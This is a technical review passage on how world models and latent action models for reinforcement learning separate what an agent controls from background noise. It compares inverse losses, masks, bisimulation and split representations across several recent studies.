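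Their example is a screen showing a grid of identical mazes, each with a moving figure, only one of which the agent controls. Without a record of the agent's actions, the learner can't identify that figure, so the encoder has to record the state of every maze. In the nine-maze environment that Lamb and colleagues used to test AC-State, each maze has 68 states. An encoder that records only the controlled maze needs 68 codes, while one that records all nine needs $68^9$, or about 31 quadrillion.

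The proof uses bits instead of mazes. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, each image shows 25 bits, and the agent controls one of them. It has two actions, one that flips its bit and one that leaves it unchanged. The agent acts once and earns 1 point if its bit is then 1. The other 24 bits each flip with probability 1/3, whatever the agent does. In the videos, the agent chooses the flipping action a third of the time, so its bit behaves exactly like the others. There are 25 possible worlds, one for each bit the agent might control, and they all produce the same distribution of videos.

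An encoder with $2^{24}$ codes could keep 24 of the 25 bits. If the agent controls the missing bit, the agent can't tell whether to flip it, so it earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. Averaged over the 25 worlds, the loss is 0.02. A counting argument shows that no encoder with $2^{24}$ codes can keep the loss at or below 0.01 in every world.

This is a stronger argument against a compact encoder than against learning from video. An encoder that outputs all 25 bits has $2^{25}$ possible codes, a huge number for an agent that treats each code as a separate state. But 25 bits is a tiny input for a neural network, and a policy that weighs each bit separately could find the useful one from a modest number of rewards.

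A few action labels would also show which bit the agent controls. If the agent acts at random, with both actions equally likely, a bit it doesn't control matches the recorded action half the time. After 12 labelled steps, the chance that any of the 24 other bits has matched every time is at most $24/2^{12}$, or about 0.6%. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the strategy behind V-JEPA 2-AC, which keeps a rich representation of video and learns from recorded actions afterwards.

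The same impossibility result holds without persistent background changes. If every bit flips with probability 1/2, the background is ordinary noise, because the bits at one step contain no information about the next. The controlled bit then has no margin, like the flag on the ring when someone presses the buttons at random, so the result still applies.

### Moving diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions in a grid world where the agent looks for a key and in two scenarios of the first-person shooter ViZDoom. To add exogenous noise, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the image. The diamonds started in new positions each episode and then followed fixed paths. They trained each encoder, froze it, and let an agent learn from its output. For comparison, they trained ACRO, the multi-step inverse model, on the same kind of data with action labels.

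Without the diamonds, forward modelling and contrastive learning both produced encoders that agents could use. An autoencoder, which reconstructs the current image, worked in the shooting game but not in the grid world. With the diamonds, contrastive learning failed completely. Forward modelling still worked, but its performance dropped sharply in the grid world, and increasing the size or number of diamonds reduced its performance much more than ACRO's. ACRO did best on all the tasks.

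How the diamonds moved mattered more than how much of the view they blocked. When they jumped to random positions at every step, forward modelling lost only a little performance. This supports the distinction between the two theorems, but not the exponential size of the gap. ACRO also had an action label for every step, so the comparison doesn't show how few labels would have been enough.

An example from the same paper shows why contrastive learning is fragile. Suppose an image has 100 noisy pixels, some showing the agent's state and the rest showing a background light, each correct 80% of the time. Two more pixels are always correct, one showing the state and the other the light. In the videos, both the state and the light flip at every step, and the encoder can store only one of them. A contrastive model can check whether two frames belong together by testing whether the state has flipped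 or whether the light has. Both tests work equally well, so the loss is the same whichever one the encoder stores, even if only one noisy pixel shows the light.

Forward modelling predicts the pixels, so its loss depends on how many of them each feature affects. The loss exceeds the minimum by $\ln 2$, plus 0.193 for each noisy pixel showing the feature that the encoder dropped. If 30 pixels show the light and 70 show the state, the excess is 6.5 for an encoder that keeps the state and 14.2 for one that keeps the light. Forward modelling therefore correctly favours keeping the state as long as the light affects fewer than half the noisy pixels.

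### Latent action models

If the missing actions are the problem, one response is to infer them from the video. A latent action model looks for a stand-in for the action in the difference between two frames. LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023, trains two networks together. An inverse model $g$ reads both frames and outputs a latent action $z$, a list of numbers. A forward model $f$ then predicts the second frame from the first frame and $z$:

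$$z=g(x,x'),\qquad \hat x'=f(x,z),\qquad \text{loss}=\|x'-\hat x'\|_2^2 .$$

Next, a policy learns to predict $z$ from the current frame across the whole video collection. A decoder then learns, from a small set of recordings with actions, to translate $z$ into real commands.

When only the robot moves, $z$ describes its movement, because that's all the forward model needs to know about the second frame. If the background also changes unpredictably, the forward model can get information about its new appearance only through $z$. Making $z$ smaller doesn't necessarily help. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that linear latent action models behave like principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. If a television behind the robot causes nine times as much variance as the robot's movement, a one-number latent action will describe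 the television.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, analysed the problem in an Ex-BMDP. They write the encoded frame as $h(s,\xi)$ and split the change between two frames into two parts:

$$h(s',\xi')-h(s,\xi)=\underbrace{h(s',\xi)-h(s,\xi)}_{\text{effect of the action}}+\underbrace{h(s',\xi')-h(s',\xi)}_{\text{background change}} .$$

For linear models, they prove that if the background noise varies in every direction of the representation, the latent action with the lowest loss always depends on the next background. If it didn't, the forward model would make errors about the background in the directions that $z$ can adjust. A different $z$ that copies the next frame in those directions would remove these errors and lower the loss.

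The condition on the noise is hard to meet. If the television and the robot occupy separate pixels, the noise doesn't vary in the robot's pixels, and a small latent action can ignore the television as long as the robot causes larger changes. The average squared size of the background change is the probability that the background changes times the average squared shift in the representation when it does. If the encoder's representation shifts half as far in response to the television, the noise therefore falls to a quarter.

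Lee and colleagues tested whether real latent actions contain the next background. They used LAPA, a latent action model for robots, and a dataset that shows the same recorded movements with a different robot body. They gave the inverse model a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the substitute robot. The forward model then predicted the next frame from the resulting latent action and the original current frame. If the latent action contained only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot in its new position.

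Instead, the prediction looked like the frame with the substitute. Accuracy was measured in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. Accuracy at predicting the true next frame fell by 7.3 dB, or about five times the squared error. Accuracy at predicting the swapped frame was only 1.9 dB below what the model achieved when both frames showed the substitute. The model was 1.4 dB worse on ordinary pairs showing the substitute than on pairs showing the original robot, so unfamiliar images can't explain most of the drop. The swap is still artificial, since real robots don't change bodies between frames.

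Lee and colleagues then trained the same kind of model from scratch on the original dataset, Bridge V2, with several remedies. In the table, an error of 0 means a linear readout recovers the robot hand's movement perfectly from the latent action, and an error of 1 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

| Training | Error in recovering movement | Frame that the swap-test prediction matches better |
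|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | swapped, by 0.7 dB |
| Same movement in two versions | 0.359 | true, by 3.2 dB |
| Frames encoded by DINOv2, a pretrained vision model | 0.315 | true, by 3.4 dB |
| With action labels | 0.120 | true, by 4.0 dB |

In the second row, the inverse model is given one version of a movement and the forward model predicts the other, so only information common to both versions helps. This requires pairs of matching recordings instead of action labels, and the pairs could come from two cameras filming the same robot. All the remedies stopped the model from copying the next frame, but labels were much better for recovering the movement. On a simulated running task with changing colours and camera angles, remedies of this kind raised the normalised return from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, a large relative gain but still a poor result.

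### A small share of action labels

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested how well a latent action model learns without action labels. They recorded 5,000 expert trajectories for each of four simulated robots, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing robot colours. With these distractions, the latent action model LAPO did worse than a policy trained only to imitate the few trajectories that had action labels.

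They then modified LAPO in several steps and called the result LAOM. Using frames up to ten steps apart doubled the quality of the latent actions, measured by how well a linear readout could recover the true actions from them. Expanding the latent action from 128 to 8,192 numbers improved quality by another factor of 2.5. LAOM also predicts encoded frames instead of pixels and trains on randomly altered images. Together, the changes improved quality eightfold but at best doubled the agents' performance.

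The larger latent action explains much of this discrepancy. Its 8,192 numbers can encode both the robot's movement and the background, so a linear readout can recover the true action from them. But the policy has to predict all 8,192 from the current frame, including those that describe the background. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that this wastes much of the policy's capacity and teaches it spurious correlations.

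Action labels helped more when they were used earlier in training. The usual procedure needs some labels at the end, to translate latent actions into commands. Nikulin and colleagues also used them while training the latent action model, by requiring a linear readout of $z$ to predict the true action. With labels for 128 trajectories, about 2.5% of the data, this raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to 0.44, where 1 is the score of an agent that imitates the full dataset with every action labelled. All the methods compared had the same labels, so the gain came from using them earlier.

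The labels also made small latent actions workable. Reducing the latent action from 8,192 to 64 numbers lowered performance by 16% with early labels and by 63% without them. The labels would have been less useful on their own, since an inverse model trained only on the labelled data was less accurate with unfamiliar backgrounds.

A score of 0.44 is still less than half of full performance. When the unlabelled videos showed three of the simulated robots and the labels came from the fourth, the method did no better than imitation from the labelled trajectories alone. Even with labels, its encoder kept information about the background videos, which a multi-step inverse model ignored, so the labels made the latent action more useful but did not make the encoder's representation an abstraction of the controllable state.

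### Two agents with different habits

The 25 worlds in the proof can also be told apart without action labels by adding a second set of videos, made by an agent that flips its bit two thirds of the time instead of one third. The other 24 bits flip equally often in both sets, so the bit whose flip rate differs must be the controlled one. This requires knowing which agent made each video, but not which actions it took.

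Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, turned this idea into an algorithm called CRAFT. It requires the two agents, A and B, to differ sufficiently in every controllable state $s$. For any two states $u$ and $v$ that can follow $s$,

$$\left|\ln\frac{\pi_A(u\mid s)}{\pi_A(v\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_B(u\mid s)}{\pi_B(v\mid s)}\right|\ge\alpha>0,$$

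where $\pi_A(u\mid s)$ is the share of agent A's visits to $s$ that lead to $u$. In the example with bits, the odds of flipping are 1 to 2 for one agent and 2 to 1 for the other. They differ by a factor of 4, so $\alpha=\ln4\approx1.39$.

Agents can behave differently overall and still fail the condition. Suppose that at a junction, agent A goes left 60% of the time, right 20% and straight ahead 20%, while agent B goes left 20% of the time, right 40% and straight ahead 40%. Each agent is as likely to go right as straight ahead, so comparing the agents can't separate those two outcomes.

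CRAFT first trains a model to estimate the log-odds that two successive frames came from agent A rather than agent B. With enough data, all pairs of frames that show the same controllable transition get nearly the same value, whatever the background. Every episode begins in the same controllable state, so each cluster of values at the first step corresponds to a different second state. For each of those states, CRAFT then looks for clusters at the next step among the videos that pass through it, and repeats this for later steps. If a classifier can't distinguish the frames in two clusters, CRAFT treats them as the same state.

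Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed is polynomial and doesn't depend on the number of background states. But it grows with $1/\alpha^4$, so agents whose log-odds differ by half as much require 16 times as much data. The proof requires that controllable states change deterministically, that every possible transition appears often enough in the combined data and in each agent's share, and that the agents ignore the background.

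CRAFT was tested on 30-step episodes with images made of 128 bits. One bit was the controllable state, and the others combined it with background bits. One agent acted at random, while the other repeated the current state three quarters of the time. The encoder had to select the controllable bit, and it was 86.4% accurate with 500 videos per agent, 97.7% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 5,000.

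A simpler method, which chose the bits that best identified the agent from two successive frames, fell from 87.4% to 82.1% as the data grew. It was vulnerable to a decoy bit that was sometimes inverted for a whole episode. Comparing the decoy across two frames showed whether the agent had repeated itself, but the decoy's value in a single frame gave no information about the state.

This is a very small test, since the encoder only had to choose one of 128 bits at each step. A harder problem for real video is the assumption that the background behaves the same way in both datasets. If one driver films in London and another in Phoenix, the weather will differ too, and comparing the two could make it look like something the drivers control. Footage of different drivers on the same roads over the same period would be a better source.

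### Pointing out the agent

A person who watches the screen of mazes could resolve the ambiguity by pointing at the right figure. Fechner and colleagues use this kind of information in MaskLAM, a version of LAPO. Someone draws a box around the robot in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model, finds the robot's pixels in the rest of the video. Training then counts prediction errors only on those pixels:

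$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(\hat x'_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of pixels that show the robot in the next frame. Describing the television in the background no longer reduces the loss, so the latent action has no reason to include it.

The MaskLAM experiments used four tasks from the same simulated control suite and ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, all with distractors. A score of 1 equals the performance of the expert that recorded the data.

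| Method | Extra information when training latent actions | Control suite, return | Meta-World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | none | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| MaskLAM | masks from SAM 2.1 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM | exact masks from the simulator | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| LAOM | 128,000 action labels | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Imperfect masks were nearly as good as exact ones. On Meta-World, MaskLAM recovered the true actions better than the other label-free methods even when its masks overlapped only about 40% with the correct ones. It still needed action labels to translate latent actions into commands, but about 2,000 labels brought it close to its best performance there. In the control suite, latent actions trained with exact masks revealed the true actions about as well as those trained with labels, but led to lower returns. Fechner and colleagues suspect that labelled training works better when the agent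 reaches situations unlike those in the recordings.

A mask covers the robot's body but leaves out other parts of the controllable state, such as a cup the robot pushes across a table. MaskLAM's networks still receive the whole image, so they can use the cup to predict how the arm will move, but the loss doesn't require them to predict where the cup ends up. Masks are also less suited to a camera mounted on the robot, because every movement of the robot changes the whole image.

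### When the agent causes most of the change

When the agent's effects dominate the image, a learner can do without extra information about the individual recordings. Misra and colleagues suggest that forward modelling could succeed if the agent's state helps predict the next frame more than anything else of the same size that the encoder could store. For example, a small encoder can't record where everyone is when a robot moves through a crowd, but recording the robot's position may improve its predictions more than recording any one pedestrian's. Misra and colleagues leave a formal proof to future work.

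They expect latent action models to work for the same reason in 3D games, where the player's action usually explains most of the change on the screen. This assumption about how the videos were made takes the place of action labels, and the videos themselves can't confirm it. The largest change may come from someone else, or from one of the agent's own actions that is irrelevant to the task. According to Lee and colleagues, latent actions learned from first-person video tend to describe camera movement instead of physical changes in the scene. A robot that learns to handle objects from such videos needs to know what the person's hands did, but the largest changes in the image may come from the person turning their head.

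## Whether adding action or reward terms changes what a world model keeps

A world model that predicts the effects of actions already uses action labels, but it could also use these labels, or rewards, in an extra training term. In 2026, several groups tested whether this changes what the encoder keeps by adding such a term to an existing predictive model and changing little else.

Most of them started from LeWorldModel (LeWM), by Maes and colleagues. Its encoder turns an image into 192 numbers, and its predictor uses these and the action to predict the encoder's next output. To prevent collapse, a Gaussian term pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The agent receives a picture of the goal but never a reward. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, it searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal's representation.

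An extra term may improve planning without changing which features the encoder keeps. It may arrange the same features so that distance to the goal is a better guide, or it may only make the encoder's output less sensitive to changes in the background.

### Slow features

Preventing collapse doesn't determine which features a model keeps. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows how a self-predictive model can minimise its whole loss without representing the agent. Suppose each training video has its own fixed background noise, and the encoder $\phi$ copies some of those pixels into a representation $s$. Then $\phi(x_{t+1})=\phi(x_t)=s$, and a predictor that repeats its input makes no error. The noise differs between videos and its pixels are independent, so the representations vary and their components are uncorrelated, as the usual penalties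 against collapse require.

In one experiment, each video showed three dots: one that moved with the agent's actions, one that moved at random and one that stayed still. A linear readout estimated the dots' positions over 17 steps from the first frame and the predictor's forecasts. The table gives its errors in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training | Agent's dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
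|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction with variance and covariance penalties | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Self-prediction with an inverse model | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Self-prediction kept the stationary dot and lost the agent. The inverse model kept the agent and lost the stationary dot, while reconstruction kept both dots. The extra term therefore changed what the representation kept, at least in this small example. Sobal and colleagues suspect that a model trained on dashcam video could likewise represent the clouds instead of the traffic.

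### Replacing the Gaussian term with an inverse loss

Ivashkov and colleagues removed LeWM's Gaussian term and added a one-step inverse model $h$. Their sensorimotor world model minimises

$$\|g(\phi(x_t),a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|h(\phi(x_t),\phi(x_{t+1}))-a_t\|_2^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the inverse loss. A constant encoder makes the first part zero, but $h$ can then only guess the average action, so the second part stays at $\lambda$ times the variance of the actions.

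They first tested a smaller version on images of coloured dots, with an encoder that outputs 64 numbers. For one controllable dot, nearly all the variation in those numbers lay along two directions, matching the dot's two coordinates. They then tried two independent dots (4 controllable dimensions), two dots that moved together (2), a controllable dot beside a random one (2), and a mixture of all these (6). In each case, the representations varied significantly in exactly that many directions. The encoder dropped the random dot, since encoding it would have made the next output harder to predict without helping to infer the action.

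Another test changed the action labels but not the way the object moved. A triangle moved and turned at random. After training, the encoder was frozen and a decoder reconstructed the triangle from its representation. When the labels included both movement and rotation, the reconstruction was sharp. When they included only movement, the decoder produced a round blur in the right place, because the encoder had dropped the angle.

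This result shows directly that what an encoder keeps can depend on what the agent controls. It doesn't show that the inverse loss alone was responsible, because removing the rotation labels also makes the angle unpredictable. The stationary dot in the experiment by Sobal and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because the encoder with the inverse model dropped the dot even though it was perfectly predictable.

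Ivashkov and colleagues then compared how well the two models planned on four simulated tasks, with goals 25 steps ahead. Their model roughly matched the Gaussian version at moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), positioning a two-link arm (Reacher) and Push-T. On the fourth, in which a robot arm moves a cube, their model succeeded 84% of the time, against 59% for the Gaussian version.

The size of that gap depends on which score is used for the baseline. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, measured a 66% success rate for the Gaussian version in their own runs, while *CF-JEPA* lists that version's published score as 74%. Random actions succeed about 48% of the time, because many cubes start near their goal. Ivashkov and colleagues also adjusted $\lambda$ for each task, from 0.1 to 30, but kept the weight of the Gaussian term fixed.

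Differences in what the representations contain explain little of the gap. Ivashkov and colleagues trained small neural networks to recover physical quantities from the frozen representations. These networks explained 99.8% of the variation in the cube's position with the inverse loss and 99.3% with the Gaussian term. For the gripper's opening, the figures were 99.2% and 98.3%.

The geometry differed more. The inverse loss concentrated the variation in a few directions that followed the controllable state, while the Gaussian term spread it over many. The planner measures straight-line distance to the goal, so variation in irrelevant directions can lead to bad plans.

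The cube task is also a poor test of perception. *CF-JEPA* reports that success on it didn't change when the researchers hid the whole scene or moved the camera so the robot was out of view. The robot's commands directly specify how its hand should move, so the planner mainly needs a usable representation of the goal.

In Push-T, less information about the block's orientation could be recovered with the inverse loss than with the Gaussian term. A linear readout explained 66% of the variation in orientation with the inverse loss and 93% with the Gaussian term. A nonlinear readout raised these figures to 88% and 99%, so part of the difference arose because the inverse loss left the orientation harder to read linearly. The nonlinear readout still left about nine times as much of the variation unexplained with the inverse loss.

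The agent turns the block only by pushing it, so a one-step inverse model can usually ignore the angle, as it can ignore a block in a robot's hand. In separate runs, Boylan and Hokamp found a similar loss, with linear scores of 51% and 79%. Planning succeeded 85.5% of the time with the inverse loss and 93.2% with the Gaussian term.

However, a linear score doesn't reliably predict planning success. Another model in the same study scored 66% on orientation, higher than the inverse version, but succeeded at planning only 62.5% of the time. A linear readout can recover information from anywhere in the representation, but planning also requires accurate forecasts and meaningful distances.

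The inverse loss didn't always prevent collapse either. On Reacher, one of Boylan and Hokamp's training runs reached 68% success, while two collapsed and reached about 12%. Several action sequences can move the arm to nearly the same place, so the exact action is hard to infer and the inverse loss does less to prevent collapse.

In their alternative, the inverse model must pick out the true action from the $N$ actions in a training batch. With a constant encoder, every transition looks the same, so the average loss can't fall below $\ln N$. With this objective, all three Reacher runs avoided collapse, but the block's orientation remained just as hard to recover.

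### When little of the image responds

The Gaussian version can lose more than a block's angle. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task called SLIM, in which a small disc pushes one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWM solves 98% of Push-T trials but solved only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. A readout located the disc no better than always guessing its average position, with an error of 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide.

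Strohm and colleagues kept the Gaussian term and added an inverse loss. The error fell to 8.5 pixels, and the average success rate over three training runs rose from 0.3% to 34.8%. Most of the successes came from scenes where the disc only had to reach a zone. On the harder pushing scenes, the success rate was 16%, compared with 0% for movement that ignored the goal and 100% for a hand-written controller with access to the simulator's state.

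They then checked what had caused the change:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Inverse loss on the encoder's outputs only | 29.8% |
| Inverse loss on the predictor's outputs only | 1.0% |
| Both losses, with actions shuffled between examples | 0.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, without the losses | 4.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, with the losses | 16.3% |

The shuffled version had the same networks and the same amount of training, so extra computation can't explain the gain. The gain depended on the true actions shaping the encoder. Together with the readouts, this is the clearest evidence outside the dot worlds that an action term can change what a world model keeps.

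Strohm and colleagues also identify when the inverse loss is needed. Under random actions, only about 0.35% of the image changed from one step to the next. Doubling the size of the objects hardly affected this figure because they still rarely moved, and LeWM still failed. When the researchers made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster, 1.65% of the image changed, and LeWM succeeded 53% of the time without an inverse loss and 59.5% with one. If actions have large visible effects, prediction may already preserve most of what the agent controls.

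The inverse loss also made the objects' positions recoverable, although the disc's movement is usually enough to infer the action. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) shows experimentally that self-prediction can represent an unpredictable feature better when that feature helps predict others. The encoder may therefore keep the objects once it represents the disc, because they help predict what happens when the disc hits them.

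On Push-T, adding the inverse loss while keeping the Gaussian term left the success rate almost unchanged at the usual planning distance, but raised it from 53% to 83% at twice that distance. The poorer Push-T results in the earlier comparisons may therefore come from removing the Gaussian term, which encourages the encoder to keep more variation than the actions require.

### Bisimulation without rewards

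An extra training target can also determine which distinctions an encoder must keep. An encoder that perfectly predicts reward and its own next representation merges only bisimilar states. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for any extra target when transitions are deterministic. The encoder must then separate observations whose target values differ, either immediately or after some sequence of actions. If the target is constant, the encoder needn't keep any distinctions.

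In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that a bisimulation method for world models can work without rewards. They start from DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, with 384 numbers for each of 196 image patches. In their maze, the direction in which these features vary most mainly reflects the background and the layout, so a new background can disrupt planning even though the agent moves as before.

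They add a second encoder that reduces each patch to 32 numbers. For two recorded states with representations $w$ and $w'$ and actions $a$ and $a'$, its bisimulation loss is

$$\big(\|w-w'\|_2-\gamma\,\|T(w,a)-T(w',a')\|_2\big)^2,$$

where $T$ predicts the next representation. This resembles the DBC loss without the difference in rewards. A dynamics loss trains $T$, and a variance term keeps the representations spread out.

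The researchers trained on the original background and then tested four new backgrounds and one scene with moving dots. They report each drop relative to the same model's original score, which gives these absolute success rates:

| Task and model | Original scene | Average over five changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, DINO-WM | 80% | 63% |
| Maze, DINO-WM trained on varied backgrounds | 82% | 76% |
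| Maze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | 80% |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 48% | 25% |
| Push-T, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 33% |

With the most disruptive background in the maze, DINO-WM fell to 48%, while JEPA-Bisim stayed at 78%. Each single-scene figure comes from 50 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. In the Push-T comparison, both models learned from only 1,000 samples, and JEPA-Bisim was less successful on the original scene. The gains in robustness are substantial, but these results don't establish that the bisimulation loss caused them.

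The bound that Liang and colleagues cite implies that the on-policy metric $d^\pi$ is zero everywhere if rewards never differ. Dropping the reward term has the same effect, so an encoder that matched the exact metric would give every image the same representation.

Toso and colleagues reply that similar transitions are enough to make states equivalent. But transitions are similar only if they lead to similar states, so without a reward or some other observed difference, nothing makes any two states dissimilar. Rudolph and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the reward difference with a difference in features from an inverse model.

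The dynamics loss doesn't prevent collapse either, because a constant representation is perfectly predictable. In JEPA-Bisim, only the variance term rules it out.

When the reward term is zero, the bisimulation loss can favour slow features. Suppose one number in the representation records a floor colour that stays fixed within each video. If two videos differ by 1 in this number now, they will also differ by 1 at the next step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the loss is $(1-0.99)^2=0.0001$. If another number records a ball's position, and the two videos differ by 1 in that number now and by 1.1 at the next step, the loss is higher, at $(1-0.99\cdot1.1)^2\approx0.008$.

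This didn't matter much in the experiments because the background didn't vary during training, so the encoder also couldn't learn that images with different backgrounds can show the same state.

The variance term is a more plausible cause of the robustness. Toso and colleagues modify it so that it no longer protects the direction of greatest variation, which they associate with the background. In their illustration, representations of the same state with different backgrounds remained apart after 50 rounds of training with the ordinary variance term. They moved closer together after 40 more rounds with the modified term, though longer training could account for some of this. The narrower encoder may also help. Testing a model with the same encoder and variance term but no bisimulation loss would separate these explanations.

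Pretrained features matter. When the researchers trained the whole encoder from scratch, success fell by an average of 29%, and by 62% with one of the new backgrounds.

The paper's theorem doesn't support using the reward-free metric $d^\pi$. It bounds the difference in planning cost between two states by a multiple of $d^\pi$, and assumes that the encoder reproduces $d^\pi$ with an error no larger than $d^\pi$ itself. Since $d^\pi$ is zero everywhere, only a constant encoder meets this condition.

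Toso and colleagues also point out that a reward predictor on the maze task quickly reached almost zero loss. This shows that the rewards were easy to predict, but the metric depends on how much rewards differ between states. The planning results support the narrower claim that an agent given its goal as a picture can plan without reward labels.

### Splitting the representation

*CF-JEPA* separates what the agent can control from what it can't, and keeps both. Each representation has 192 numbers, 128 for the controllable part and 64 for the uncontrollable part. One predictor uses the action to forecast the controllable part, and another forecasts the uncontrollable part without the action.

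One inverse model learns to predict the action from the controllable part. A second learns to predict it from the uncontrollable part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. LeWM's Gaussian term applies to both parts, but the planner uses only the controllable part.

The distractors were two coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering the task. Each table cell gives success on clean images, then success for models trained and tested with the rectangles. The clean scores for the first two models come from their original papers.

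| Task | Gaussian term (LeWM) | Inverse loss alone | Split representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.61 → 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 → 0.33 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

With two rectangles, the split clearly helped only on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image. The other two models collapsed on that task. A decoder could redraw the arm from the controllable part of the split model but not from the other models' representations, so the split model contained information about the arm that the others lacked.

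The split helped on more tasks as the number of distractors increased. On Push-T with 64 rectangles, the success rate was 57% with the split and 27% with the inverse loss alone. On TwoRoom with 32 rectangles, the rates were 82% and 46%.

The comparison doesn't show whether the split was necessary, because the split model also has a Gaussian term, which the model with the inverse loss alone lacks. Testing the split would require an undivided model with both the inverse loss and the Gaussian term, like the one Strohm and colleagues used on SLIM.

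The split can also put useful information where the planner can't use it. On Push-T, the model did better when trained with distractors, even on clean test images. *CF-JEPA* suggests that without distractors there is little uncontrollable information to fill the 64 numbers reserved for it. The Gaussian term still requires those numbers to vary, so some information about the block ends up there. Readouts from the controllable part support this explanation. Training with distractors raised the variation they explained by 7 percentage points for the block's angle and 10 points for its position.

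### Content, geometry and robustness

The three methods keep and lose different things:

| Method | Keeps | Can lose | Task that would expose the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse loss (Ivashkov and colleagues) | What reveals the last action | Objects the agent moves indirectly, and anything it can't move | Turning a block to an exact angle |
| Reward-free bisimulation (Toso and colleagues) | Whatever the variance term protects and the predictor can forecast | Features that vary in the same direction as the background | Planning in mazes with different walls |
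| Split representation (*CF-JEPA*) | Controllable features for planning, other features separately | Uncontrollable features, from the planner's point of view | Catching a ball that moves by itself |

In the dot worlds, on SLIM and on Reacher with distractors, the action terms changed which features the model kept. On the cube task, the inverse loss mostly changed the geometry of the representation. The evidence for JEPA-Bisim concerns robustness, since its planning tests don't measure which features the encoder kept.

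None of the planning tasks required a feature that the agent couldn't influence. Each goal was an arrangement the agent could put in place, such as the position of a ball, an arm or a block. These models would have planned just as well without representing a traffic light or the random bit in Pendharkar's experiment. The tests therefore suited methods that keep what the agent controls, and couldn't show what such methods lose when reward depends on something else.

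## Whether more varied goals make the abstractions converge

Most of the conflicts so far involve an agent with one task or a narrow range of tasks. The delivery robot can ignore its lamp only because nobody rewards it for signalling. Someone who expects all three views to produce the same abstraction can therefore argue that the differences come from narrow tasks and will fade as an agent gets more goals. For bisimulation, we can work out exactly what extra goals do.

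### Bisimulation for a family of rewards

The standard definition of bisimulation uses a single reward function. To extend it to a family of reward functions, we require any two merged states to earn the same reward for every action under every function in the family. The condition on transitions between groups stays the same. The algorithm that splits groups in rounds still finds the coarsest such abstraction, but its first round separates states that differ in any of the rewards.

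With no rewards, all states stay merged. Each new reward adds conditions a grouping must meet and removes none, so a grouping that works for 100 rewards also works for any 50 of them. Adding rewards therefore either makes the coarsest abstraction finer or leaves it unchanged.

The abstraction for a family of tasks can separate states that the abstraction for each task alone would merge. Suppose a button in each of two rooms controls a red bulb and a blue bulb. In the first room, pressing it lights both bulbs or neither, with equal probability. In the second, it lights exactly one, chosen at random. If only red light earns a reward, the rooms are bisimilar, because the red bulb comes on half the time in both. The same is true if only blue light earns a reward. But an abstraction for both rewards has to separate the rooms, because only the first can lead to a state with both bulbs lit.

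This extra distinction matters for algorithms that repeatedly update estimates of value. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that an agent can express every updated estimate using only its abstraction's groups if and only if the abstraction is a bisimulation. An agent that kept the four combinations of bulbs separate but merged the rooms would lose this guarantee, even on the task that rewards only red light.

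### Two limits

Now suppose the family contains a reward for every possible next image, so that for each image $y$ there is a task that pays 1 when $y$ comes next. The expected reward for taking action $a$ after seeing image $x$ is then $P(y\mid x,a)$, and any two merged images must satisfy

$$P(y\mid x_1,a)=P(y\mid x_2,a)\quad\text{for all }y\text{ and }a.$$

The condition on groups follows because the probability of entering a group is the sum of the probabilities of its images. The coarsest bisimulation therefore merges two images exactly when they give the same forecast for every action. In this limit, the reward view and action-conditioned prediction agree.

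A single goal can be enough to reach this limit. If the number of images is finite, a reward that assigns a different, randomly chosen value to each next image will almost certainly do it. Two images with different forecasts would have the same expected reward only if those values happened to satisfy an exact equation. Such a reward would be bizarre, since it would favor some arrangements of clouds over others.

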